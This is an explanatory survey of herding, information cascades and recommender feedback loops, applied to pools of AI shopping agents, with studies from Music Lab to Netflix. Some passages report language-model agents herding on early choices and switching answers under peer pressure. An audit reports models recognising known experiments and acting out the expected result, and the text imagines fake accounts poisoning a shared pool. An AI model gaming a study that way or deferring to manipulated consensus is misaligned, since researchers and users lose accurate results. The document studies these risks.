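- If the adviser is less reliable than a household trial, its users start copying earlier purchases before the independent buyers do, and its recommendation never becomes public. Wrong cascades become more likely than in the original model once more than half of buyers use it. With few users, and with coin flips to settle ties, they become less likely.
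- If the adviser is more reliable than two agreeing trials together, which means above 84.5% here, the street is wrong exactly when the adviser is. A 90% reliable adviser leads to a wrong cascade 10% of the time, whether many buyers use it or few.
- Between these levels, greater accuracy can backfire. When one buyer in ten uses the adviser, the risk of a wrong cascade jumps by about three percentage points at one level of accuracy and by about four at another. The adviser then has to become four or five points more accurate to bring the risk back down.

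The jumps happen because making a recommendation slightly stronger can change the number of independent purchases needed to confirm or overturn it. At 84.5%, for example, independent buyers can no longer overturn it.

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where everyone sees the same AI prediction. In the model, if the AI is at least as accurate as one person's impression, the first person follows it, everyone else does too, and nobody's own evidence is ever recorded.

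Lu and colleagues compared this with data from 480 sequences in which 11 people in turn judged whether a news story was true. The AI was right 75% of the time and people's own first impressions were right about 51.5% of the time, so in theory everyone should have followed the AI. But the average person gave the AI's prediction about half as much weight as their own impression, though a minority trusted the AI more than themselves. On average, people gave the prediction as much weight as 3.5 earlier participants' judgements, or about six if they saw it before forming an impression.

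The order effect suggests that a personal agent might benefit from recording its own evidence before it consults the pool, although the experiment tested people. Lu and colleagues also found in simulations that giving users different AI signals kept the crowd better informed. They assumed the signals were independent, so using agents with different base models would help less if those models tend to make the same mistakes.

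### How the assumptions compare with real pools

In Acemoglu and colleagues' aggregation model, each agent gets one piece of evidence at the start and none afterward. Real households keep using their vacuum cleaners, so new results could correct a bad first estimate. Products also change. If a software update shortens A's battery life, an aggregator with ρ = 0.986 needs about 49 rounds to move halfway to the new figure, even if every household immediately reports it correctly. The model doesn't account for this delay, so it can't be used to determine the best updating speed for a real pool.

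In the aggregation model, the first piece of evidence also takes no effort to get, whereas personal agents have to work for theirs through trials and research. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, find that accurate personal advice can weaken people's incentive to learn for themselves, to the point where general knowledge eventually disappears. In their model, better sharing of knowledge that people have produced always raises welfare. This need not conflict with the warnings about aggregators, because the shared knowledge is what people have worked out themselves, while the harm in the aggregation model comes from pooling beliefs that the pool has already shaped.

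All of these models assume that contributors are honest, and the averaging model is especially vulnerable when some are not. Suppose the 30 fake accounts run by B's maker join the 100 honest contributors and repeat their ten-minute battery claim in every round. If the aggregator gives them any weight and households rely on it, every honest estimate eventually drifts to ten minutes. Slower updating only delays the drift. Fresh honest measurements could stop it partway, but the model doesn't include any.

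The models also allow only one right answer for everyone, and even the two-topic version has just one for noise and one for pet hair. If the households start from their earlier star ratings for A, an evenly connected street converges on the average of 4.4. The learning gap is then zero, although the 20 pet homes, which gave A two stars, now rate it more than twice as highly.

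## Herding experiments with people and with AI agents

In the cascade models, the first few purchases can decide which product wins. This is hard to confirm in a real market, because each market runs only once and we can't observe whether the 100 households would have bought B after a different start. To get around this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a small market and ran several copies of it in parallel in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

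### Music Lab

Their experiment, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Each person saw the names of the bands and songs, picked some to listen to, rated them and could then download them. One group chose independently. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The counts started at zero in every world, so a song's popularity could develop separately in each.

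Salganik and colleagues ran this design twice. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a new random order for each person, so a popular song had a higher download count beside it but no better position. In the second, the songs in each world appeared in one column with the most downloaded at the top.

People in the independent group had nobody to copy, so a song's share of their downloads measures its appeal. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Different songs also became hits in different worlds, and both effects were stronger with the ranked list. The most appealing songs never did very badly and the least appealing never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

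When people could see the counts, their choices became more concentrated within each world and differed more between worlds, as with the two circles of households that copied different early buyers.

Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertising and media attention add to it. Their participants could take part only once and could not share opinions.

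### How human crowds corrected themselves

An early lead does not have to last. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, gives a condition for a worse product to keep its lead:

P(next buyer chooses B) ≥ share of earlier buyers who chose B

Suppose only 15% of households would choose B on their own, but by chance 95% of the first buyers did. If later buyers give equal weight to their own judgement and the sales figures, 55% of the next group will choose B. If that group is as large as the first, B's total share falls to 75%, and only 45% of the third group will choose B. As long as buyers give their own judgement some fixed weight, B's share eventually returns to 15%. For B to stay ahead, buyers have to respond to a majority more than proportionally, as the agents in the cascade model do when they copy outright after two matching purchases.

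People seem to respond less sharply than that. Van de Rijt reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which participants drew a coloured ball, saw earlier participants' guesses about which urn the balls came from, and earned money for guessing correctly. When about 90% of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of the next participants also guessed wrong. When about 64% were wrong, 57% did. Participants would have earned more by giving other people's guesses more weight, but because they gave them less, their own guesses kept adding private evidence to the sequence.

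He found a similar drift in Music Lab after splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. For each half, he measured the rank correlation between the songs' download ranking and their ranking by appeal, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average rose from 0.63 to 0.78 with the grid and from 0.57 to 0.66 with the ranked list. In the later half, samples of independent downloads of the same size scored 0.79 for the grid and 0.75 for the ranked list, so the grid worlds had almost fully recovered and the ranked-list worlds had recovered only partly.

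Crowds can recover even from a deliberately false chart. In a follow-up to Music Lab, Salganik and Watts reversed the download chart partway through, so the most popular song appeared last with the lowest count. This gave the weaker song in 20 pairs a false advantage. Van de Rijt shows that the better song gained ground in every pair, although the experiment ended before all of them had recovered. He also ran a longer online experiment with seven choices between two items, and the better option eventually took the lead in every trial.

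These results apply to buyers who can see and consider the unpopular options. An agent that retrieves only the three best-selling vacuum cleaners from a pool would not meet that condition, because it cannot apply its private judgement to a product it never looks at. Correction also takes time, so in a group of 100 households, many could buy the wrong machine before much correction has happened.

### The same market with AI agents

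In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated Music Lab with 168,480 AI agents. They ran 17 worlds for each of 13 language models, with 1,440 agents in one independent world and 720 in each of 16 influence worlds. Eight of the influence worlds showed counts beside songs in random order ("weak influence"), and the other eight showed counts and sorted the songs by them ("strong influence").

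The original songs might have been in the models' training data, so Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new ones. Each agent received an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It read the 48 titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised the count that the next agent saw.

They measured how far each influence world moved from the independent one with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

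D = Σᵢ p(i) · log[ p(i) / p₀(i) ]

Here p(i) is song i's share of recommendations in the influence world and p₀(i) is its share in the independent world, after a small adjustment that prevents division by zero. D is zero when the shares are identical. If a street that would independently buy 80 As and 20 Bs instead bought 20 As and 80 Bs, D would be 0.83. D averaged 1.19 across the 13 models under strong influence, though values for two products and for 48 songs are only roughly comparable.

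The other measure, unpredictability, is the average gap in a song's share between two worlds with the same model and the same kind of influence:

U = (1/48) · Σᵢ (average of |pⱼ(i) − pₖ(i)| over all 28 pairs of worlds j and k)

Under strong influence, U averaged 2.4 percentage points, more than the average song's share of 2.1% (100% divided among 48 songs). Between random halves of the independent worlds, the gap was about 0.3 points.

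On average, the AI agents' divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence, but models differed widely. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far as people. All 13 models were more unpredictable than people under weak influence, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

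Songs' positions in the list, rather than their popularity, may explain part of the human result under strong influence. Even when the order was random, people tended to choose songs near the top, perhaps because they didn't want to scroll through all 48. Most of the models chose almost evenly from the whole list. The weak-influence comparison is therefore clearer than the strong-influence one, because position could not favour popular songs.

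Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether a song's appeal or the choices of the first 30 agents in its world better predicted its later success. The table gives the correlations for people and four of the models.

| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
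| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's success better than its appeal did in 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and in all 13 under strong influence. For people, this was true only with the ranked list. A high correlation with the first 30 agents' choices does not by itself prove copying, because agents built on the same model tend to like the same songs anyway. This shared taste may explain much of GPT-5's result, since its songs also did about as well as their appeal would predict. In the Gemma worlds, appeal had almost no bearing on success, and later agents reproduced the early ranking nearly perfectly.

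Nobody planted false recommendations in this experiment. But if the maker of B could place its 30 fake accounts at the start of a pool whose agents behaved like Gemma's, those accounts would probably determine the ranking for everyone who came later.

The AI worlds did not reliably correct themselves either. When Hashemi and colleagues applied van de Rijt's split-half test, the changes differed in direction between models and between worlds, and averaged close to zero under strong influence. The lack of correction matters most for the models that had moved furthest from the independent ranking, since a GPT-5 world that stayed near it throughout had little to correct. The sequences ended after 720 agents, so a slower recovery remains possible.

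### Which agents herded less

More capable models tended to herd less. Hashemi and colleagues compared each model's divergence with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from tests of coding, science and other tasks. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weak-influence result fell just short of statistical significance. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, diverged much less than the others.

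The scores ranged from 1 for Gemma 3 4B to 48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 13 models are older than GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI used to launch its personal agents. If the trend continues, today's best models would herd less than any in the experiment. But 13 models is a small sample, and they differ in size and training as well as capability. A household's agent may also use a small, cheap model for routine purchases.

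Letting agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four also helped. Average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell in every model. One likely reason is that a title gives little information about a song, so the count is often the most informative thing an agent sees when deciding what to read. An agent choosing a vacuum cleaner would usually have specifications, test reports and its user's history as well. Reading more product pages takes software little effort, so this is a practical way to reduce herding, though unpredictability fell only from 2.4 to 2.0 points.

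Making the eight non-reasoning models' output less random slightly increased their average divergence, so it did not reduce the effect.

The comparison with people is rough, because people listened to songs and downloaded them, while agents read lyrics and recommended songs. Finding out whether these differences explain part of the gap would require a human experiment matched to the agents' task. All the agents in each world were built on the same model, whereas a real pool might mix several.

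The task did not reward accuracy, and its recommendations could not be right or wrong in the way a choice of vacuum cleaner can be. Both measures also compare only totals, not who received each recommendation. A world could match the independent shares exactly while recommending jazz to metal fans and metal to jazz fans, so a low divergence does not show that the 20 pet homes would get the vacuum cleaner they need.

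### Tallies and conversations

Agents may also change their answers simply because they are told how others chose. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) had agents answer multiple-choice questions, showed them other agents' answers, and counted how often they switched. Agents switched 48% of the time on average when a single peer gave the answer they had rated second best. The rate was 9% on a set of science questions and 69% on a set of questions about global opinion. Agents switched most when they had been unsure of their first answer.

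*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reran part of this experiment with GPT-4o mini on 2,152 questions. This time, the agent had a four-turn conversation with peers who favoured another answer, and had to infer their views from it. The agent switched answers less often, and in some configurations it never switched. The paper concludes that the original herding was probably an artefact of the set-up.

That conclusion seems too strong. The reported odds of switching were 1.54 times as high in the original set-up as after a conversation. If half the agents switched in the original set-up, about 39% would switch after a conversation. The new version also withheld the group's overall verdict, so agents may have switched less because they had weaker evidence of disagreement.

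Discussion can be more persuasive than a tally. Cho and colleagues showed agents their peers' answers in five ways: as a count, as a percentage, as lists of the agents supporting each answer, as each agent's individual answer, and as individual answers with reasons. Agents switched answers most often when they saw reasons, sometimes even when more peers agreed with them than disagreed. This effect appeared mainly on factual questions and was negligible on questions of opinion. A written lesson explaining why B is better at picking up pet hair could therefore sway other agents more than B's sales figures, whether or not the lesson is true.

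The 2026 rerun of Music Lab is part of a wider audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour. The audit raises the concern that models recognise famous experiments and act out the expected result. When six recent models read the instructions for these simulations, they identified the purpose in 65% of cases. Music Lab is well known, so some models in the rerun may have recognised it. But the most capable models, which would presumably recognise it most easily, herded least, so acting out the expected result seems unlikely to fully explain what the rerun found.

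The audit's criteria also favor the Music Lab rerun over the experiment by Cho and colleagues. They rule out a tally that a researcher made up but allow influence through a shared environment that other agents have changed, and the counts in the rerun came from earlier agents' recommendations. The audit is aimed at studies that use AI agents as stand-ins for people, and it exempts studies of how machines themselves behave in groups.

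The tally is the realistic set-up for a pool of purchases or star ratings, since an agent looking up a vacuum cleaner would see a number and would rarely talk to the agents behind it. A pool of written lessons is closer to the version in which agents saw answers with reasons. Four-turn conversations would better represent agents that negotiate or consult one another directly. None of these experiments tested a pool like SkillClaw, whose users may never see how many contributors' records support an instruction.

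### Predicting a cascade from one agent

A developer can show an AI agent the same situation thousands of times before a market opens, which is hard to do with people. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, used repeated tests to forecast how political posts would spread among 1,000 agents. Each agent saw a post, learned that m of the k accounts it followed supported it, and decided whether to share it. Baumann and Starnini asked the model 200 times for each combination of m and k, and the fraction of yes answers gave the probability f(m, k) that an agent would share the post.

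An agent gets another chance to share each time one more of its contacts does. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is therefore:

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] · [1 − f(2, k)] · … · [1 − f(m, k)]

Suppose an agent has ten contacts and a 5% chance of sharing a post after one of them does, 10% after two and 20% after three. The chance that it has shared by the time three contacts have is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 32%. Baumann and Starnini put F into a standard model of how behaviour spreads through a network. The model's forecasts closely matched full simulations with 1,000 language-model agents, including how many initial sharers a post needed to spread widely.

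The forecasts failed when they ignored how many contacts an agent had. If two of an agent's ten contacts had shared a post, the agent almost never shared it. If 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post, although the proportion was the same. In networks with a few very well-connected agents, a forecast based on the average response predicted that a post would take off with only a handful of initial sharers. The forecast based on the full measurements predicted that it would need 4% to 13% of agents to share it initially.

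A household's agent in a shopping pool might react very differently to "15 of the last 16 buyers chose A" and "150 of the last 160 buyers chose A". A developer would have to measure its reactions to both, using the exact wording the pool will display. The same measurements would show whether agents meet van de Rijt's condition for a wrong product to keep its lead.

The close match is less surprising because the simulated agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so the measurements captured everything they could respond to. Baumann and Starnini tested one small model, Mistral 7B, with four posts and a prompt that told it to maximize engagement. Even this small test took about two million queries per post.

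Testing personal agents would take more measurements because each agent has its own user's history. At a minimum, a developer would have to test agents from homes with and without pets separately, and repeat the tests with strong, weak and conflicting evidence from the household's own trial. The formula for F also would not apply to an agent that remembers what it saw yesterday, because the formula treats every decision as independent of the one before.

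## Field experiments and simulations on whether recommenders make consumption more alike

People and agents in the herding experiments took part only once, whereas recommender systems have combined the behaviour of returning customers for decades. That makes recommenders the closest working example of a pool of learned preferences. On Netflix, each play is a contribution, a model trained on everyone's plays is the aggregation rule, and the output is a personal homepage for each subscriber. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) report in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix, where people watched nearly 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026.

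Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which means finding customers with similar histories and suggesting what those customers chose. Such a system could help the 20 pet homes on the vacuum-cleaner street even if nobody recorded pet ownership, because households that buy dog food would also tend to like B. But it needs enough data about B to detect the connection.

### How popularity bias arises

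Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to suggest popular products more often than users' tastes justify. Aridor and colleagues show how it can arise in a system that makes the best possible use of limited data. Their recommender gives each product j a score for each user:

score(j) = μⱼ + wⱼ · ηⱼ

wⱼ = δλⱼσ² / (1 + δλⱼσ²)

Here μⱼ is the product's average appeal, and ηⱼ is a rough estimate of how far this user's taste for it differs from the average. The weight wⱼ, which lies between 0 and 1, rises with the amount of data on the product (λⱼ), how much the technology can extract from that data (δ), and how much tastes vary (σ²). When there is little data, wⱼ is close to zero and the score is close to the product's average appeal.

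In the earlier star ratings, A averaged 4.4 and B averaged 2.6, but a household with pets would give A two stars and B five. Its ratings differ from the average by −2.4 for A and +2.4 for B. Suppose δλσ² is 1 for A and 0.25 for B, because A has four times as many buyers. The recommender then multiplies these differences by weights of 0.5 and 0.2 and adds them to the averages, so A scores 3.2 and B scores 3.08. It suggests A, which the household would dislike, even though both estimates of the household's taste are correct. If better technology doubles δ, the weights rise to 0.67 and 0.33, A scores 2.8 and B scores 3.4, and the recommender correctly suggests B.

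In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2008) point out that common recommenders can't suggest products with little sales history, even to customers who would like them. This bias can sustain itself, as it did when no agent would try machine C even though it was better.

### Three meanings of diversity

Research on recommenders uses the word "diversity" for at least three things: the variety in one user's choices, the differences between users, and how evenly total demand is spread over products. The usual measure of similarity between two users is the Jaccard index, which is the number of products both have chosen divided by the number that either has chosen. A common measure of concentration is the Gini coefficient:

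G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² · x̄)

Here n is the number of products, xᵢ is the number of sales of product i, and x̄ is the average number of sales per product. G is 0 when all products sell equally. With 80 sales of product A and 20 of product B, G is 120 / 400 = 0.3. If everyone buys A, G is 0.5, the maximum for two products. With many products, the maximum is close to 1.

The three measures can move separately. Suppose four households choose from four cleaning products, P, Q, R and S:

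| What the four households buy | Products per household | Similarity (Jaccard) | Concentration (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P; Q; R; S | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P and Q each | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All four products each | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| P each | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) use the change from the first row to the second as an example in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*. Every household discovers something new, but all four end up with identical consumption, and two products disappear from the market. In the third row, the households' consumption is also identical, but demand is perfectly even across products.

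The Netflix experiment uses another measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares. When each household owns one vacuum cleaner, the HHI is almost the same as the chance that two random households own the same machine, which was the earlier measure of similarity. When people choose many films or songs, concentration and similarity between users can differ.

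### The Netflix experiment

Netflix periodically withholds its latest recommender improvements from a small share of subscribers to measure how much they help. Aridor and colleagues analysed one such test, which covered 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days between February and April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was before the test. The other group had the version most customers use, which engineers kept updating. The updates changed the models, the training data and the weight given to signals such as viewing time and thumbs-up ratings, but none targeted titles by popularity.

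The analysis ranked titles by total plays and divided them into the top 5%, the next 45% and the bottom 50%. The updated recommender suggested fewer titles from the top group and more from the middle group, while recommendations from the bottom group changed little. Viewing shifted in the same way. The HHI fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays.

A 1.2% drop is small. On the vacuum-cleaner street, one household switching from A to B would lower the index by more than that. But it came from two months of routine work on a system that was already highly developed, and people also watched slightly more:

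| Outcome | Change with the updated recommender |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played per subscriber | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Share of plays that came from recommendations | +0.5% |

Subscribers also watched 1.3% more titles for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter, and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. Both measures fell slightly as a proportion of everything they played, probably because better suggestions also persuaded people to start extra titles that they cared less about.

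Aridor and colleagues use their scoring model to explain the shift toward moderately popular titles. Recommenders already suggest the biggest hits to their fans, so a better algorithm adds little. Moderately popular titles have enough viewers for a better algorithm to predict who would like them. Niche titles have too little data and too few potential fans, and in the model they gain most only when the technology improves much further.

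The experiment compares two recommenders, so it can't show what people would watch without one. It also doesn't report how similar subscribers were to each other. Demand became less concentrated, but each person also played more titles, which makes two people's histories more likely to overlap. The results group titles by popularity rather than subscribers by taste, so, like the totals in the Music Lab rerun, they can't show whether people with rare preferences benefited. All the authors worked at Netflix during the project.

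### Personal suggestions and popularity lists

A pool that ignores individual tastes would resemble a best-seller list, and two other studies compare personal recommendations with something close to one. In a two-week experiment in 2019, Holtz and colleagues showed a row of ten podcasts to 852,937 Spotify users who had never played a podcast on the service. One group saw the most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country, and the other saw suggestions based on the music they listened to.

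Personalized recommendations raised podcast streams per user by 28.9%. Among people who streamed anything, the variety of categories in a person's listening was 11.5% lower, while the differences between people were 6.0% greater. On the street, the equivalent would be homes with pets reading only about pet hair and the other homes reading only about noise.

The effect on differences between people came from the app's home screen, where the suggestions appeared. Those differences didn't change significantly in the rest of the app. The suggestions stayed fixed for the two weeks, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a recommender learns from choices it has influenced.

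In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) built a model of viewing from the records of two million Netflix subscribers. They estimate that replacing the current recommender with a popularity ranking would cut engagement by 12% and make consumption much less diverse. Returning to matrix factorization, the method Netflix used about ten years earlier, would cut engagement by 4% and also reduce diversity. Random suggestions would cut engagement by 16% and add very little diversity.

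These figures are model estimates, not experimental results, and most of the authors worked at Netflix. But the model predicted fairly well how viewers switched between titles in a separate randomized experiment, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and measured switching.

### Simulations of the feedback loop

Simulations can follow a recommender for much longer and compare it with having no recommender. Fleder and Hosanagar start with a simple model of households with similar tastes. Without a recommender, each household buys machine A with probability 0.7 and machine B otherwise. The recommender always suggests whichever machine has sold more, and households accept the suggestion half the time. The next household therefore buys A with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.85 if A leads, and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 if B leads.

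In 73% of runs, the share of A, the better-liked machine, settles at 85%. In the other 27%, it settles at 35%, and the less-liked machine stays ahead permanently. The recommender fully backs whichever machine leads, however narrow the lead, which is the more-than-proportional response that van de Rijt's condition requires.

Fleder and Hosanagar simulated 50 customers and 50 products with working recommendation algorithms. Without recommendations, the Gini coefficient of sales averaged 0.72. A standard collaborative filter raised it to 0.81, and a version that marked down popular products raised it to 0.74. A list of the five best-sellers raised it to 0.85. So the same collaborative filter makes sales more concentrated if customers previously had no guidance, and less concentrated if it replaces a best-seller list.

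The version that gave popular products less weight also raised the average number of different products each customer bought from 1.67 to 1.83, though customers often discovered the same products as each other. With the standard filter, the average fell from 1.67 to 1.47.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users and compared several algorithms with an ideal recommender that knew each user's true preferences. When the algorithms were trained only once, users became slightly more similar than under the ideal recommender, then returned to its level. When the algorithms were repeatedly retrained on behaviour they had already influenced, much like the shared adviser in the aggregation models, users became increasingly similar without getting more out of their choices.

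The users who benefited least from the recommender also tended to be those whose choices had become most like those of similar users. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with minority preferences may be at particular risk, because a simplified model of taste represents them poorly. A popularity ranking made choices across the community most alike. Content filtering, which matches users to a product's attributes, had the weakest effect.

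In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) took real records from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, then simulated the next 24 months with eight recommendation algorithms, each retrained monthly. For each choice, a simulated user followed the recommender with probability η, the adoption rate, and otherwise chose from a mix of generally popular items, personal favourites and unfamiliar items.

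On the Amazon data, demand usually became more concentrated as users relied more on the recommender. With the SpectralCF algorithm, the Gini coefficient was 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 when everyone always did. In one comparison, raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. Similarity between users more than doubled under three of the algorithms as adoption rose from zero to 100%.

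The effects were much smaller in the Last.fm data, where concentration changed little and similarity between users rose by at most 15%. Similarity fell slightly with ItemKNN, which suggests items that often appear together in users' histories. One likely reason is that the Last.fm users had 9,254 artists to choose from, compared with 1,448 items in the Amazon data, so their histories overlapped less from the start.

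Checking what share of the items each algorithm recommended might have identified the riskiest algorithms in advance. In accuracy tests before the Amazon simulation, the three algorithms that later concentrated demand most steeply recommended only 2% to 7% of the items, while the other five recommended 39% to 71%. SGL, the most accurate algorithm on two of the three measures, also recommended the largest share of items, so recommending a wide range did not require sacrificing accuracy.

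The evidence on the variety of each user's choices is harder to interpret. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) concluded in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* that the feedback loop makes individual purchases more diverse. In the 2026 paper, users who relied more on recommendations also often spread their choices more evenly, especially on Last.fm. But at any fixed adoption rate, each user's choices became less even over time.

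That decline is weak evidence against recommenders, because it happened at every adoption rate, including zero. The simulated users' habit of returning to their favourites could produce it without any recommendations. The measure also covers only items a user has already chosen. A household that has bought coffee, filters and dust bags once each has a Gini coefficient of 0. If it buys coffee ten more times, the coefficient rises to 0.51, although the household still uses all three products.

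### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears when the comparisons are set side by side.

| Study | Compared with | One user's variety | Similarity between users | Concentration of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix experiment | Older recommender | More titles | Not reported | Lower |
| Spotify experiment | Popular podcasts | Narrower | Lower | Not a main outcome |
| 50-product simulation, standard filter | No recommender | Narrower | Higher | Higher |
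| 50-product simulation, standard filter | Best-seller list | Not reported | Not reported | Lower |
| 100-user simulation with retraining | Ideal recommender | Not reported | Higher | Depends on algorithm |
| Amazon simulation | Users' own choices | Little change | Higher for some algorithms | Usually higher |
| Last.fm simulation | Users' own choices | More even | Little change | Little change |

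The effect of personal recommendations depended most on what they replaced. They reduced concentration or similarity when they replaced a popularity list or an older recommender, and usually increased it when they replaced independent choice.

The studies that compare recommendations with independent choice are simulations, and their results depend on how the simulated users behave. Holtz and colleagues cite a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which introducing a recommender reduced the diversity of total sales without narrowing individual choices. Holtz and colleagues suggest that differences in algorithm, setting and measure could explain why the Spotify study found the opposite. For example, Lee and Hosanagar counted sales of individual products, while the Spotify study compared 13 broad podcast categories.

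The studies also differ in length. The Spotify test ended after two weeks and the Netflix test after 60 days, while the Amazon and Last.fm simulations covered two years of monthly retraining. The short field experiments are better evidence of how people respond to suggestions, but they can't rule out a slow drift towards sameness. Before the Netflix test began, the recommender had also spent many years learning from behaviour it influenced, and the effects were already present in both groups.

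The amount of data per item helps explain why improvements at Netflix favoured the middle group. A service with fewer users might have enough data only for its hits, so a better algorithm could leave viewing of most other titles unchanged.

### What carries over to pools of agents

Whether an agent pool makes purchases more alike will also depend on what it replaces. If the 100 households would otherwise buy the best-seller, a pool that takes their circumstances into account would probably make their purchases more varied. If their agents would otherwise reach independent conclusions, the same pool could make purchases more alike, although the agents may make similar choices even before they share anything.

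Agents may also follow suggestions more consistently than people do. A Netflix subscriber can scroll past a row of films, but an agent that always buys the pool's top-ranked product has an adoption rate of 100%. In the Amazon simulations, the algorithms with the strongest effects made users more similar at an accelerating rate as adoption approached 100%. Agents that still compare a few products themselves could therefore noticeably reduce this effect.

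The Netflix result may be too optimistic for products that people rarely buy. Subscribers play titles often, while a household might buy a vacuum cleaner once in ten years. Apart from a few best-sellers, most vacuum cleaner models in an agent pool could have as little data as Netflix's niche titles. The items in the Amazon simulation also seem to be broad categories such as coffee, so it provides little evidence about competing models of the same product.

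Personal agents can work around missing purchase data because they can read about a product and already know their users. An agent that knows about the household's two dogs can look up B's brush design even if no similar household has bought B. This resembles content filtering, the approach that made users least alike in the simulations by Chaney and colleagues. The workaround succeeds only if product descriptions are accurate and the agent doesn't let a popularity score override them.

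Deliberately showing less popular options can reveal demand that a pool has missed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that wanted people to go to bed earlier. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked videos of celebrities recommending sleep higher for a random group of users. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

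Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content. Those users therefore produced too little data for the recommender to correct this. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender went on suggesting related videos. Similarly, a pool could briefly recommend B to a random selection of households, which might reveal how well it suits homes with pets.

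But the platform learned from the extra data what kept people watching, which was the opposite of what the campaign was for. A pool of personal agents would need to learn from households' satisfaction as well as their clicks and purchases. Another risk is that a manufacturer could pay for a week of extra exposure and keep some of the advantage long after the promotion ended.

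## How alike AI shopping agents choose before they share anything

If nearly every agent on the street already buys the same vacuum cleaner, a pool cannot make their purchases much more alike. Suppose the 100 households use agents that run on one base model and share nothing, and 95 households end up with A. The chance that two random households own the same machine is then about 90%, compared with 68% if every home had the machine that suits it. If the agents then join a pool and all 100 buy A, the pool has raised that chance by only about ten percentage points. A pool that recorded pet ownership might even lower it to 68%.

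Nearly all the agents covered by the *2025 AI Agent Index* rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) argue in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* that even agents from different families can be expected to choose similarly, because language models tend to reproduce average patterns in their training data and the leading models learn from largely overlapping text. Their paper is theoretical, but other researchers have measured what agents buy.

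### A mock shop with randomized listings

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a simulated online shop called ACES for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* An agent receives a request, sees a page of typically eight products, and picks one. The researchers repeat the request many times, shuffling the products' positions, and a product's "market share" is the fraction of runs in which the agent picks it. The repeated runs roughly simulate many households sending the same request to separate copies of one model.

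Agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and never bought some of the others. Different models favoured different products, and a model update could drastically change market shares even though the products stayed the same. Neighbours who all relied on one model could switch from A to B overnight after an update, without any new evidence about either machine.

To find out what drives these choices, Allouah and colleagues also randomized prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which product i has a score uᵢ and the agent picks it with probability:

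P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The score depends on the product itself, its position and the randomized features. The table shows how one change to a listing affects a product that an agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time. The figures for reviews and price follow from the fitted model.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
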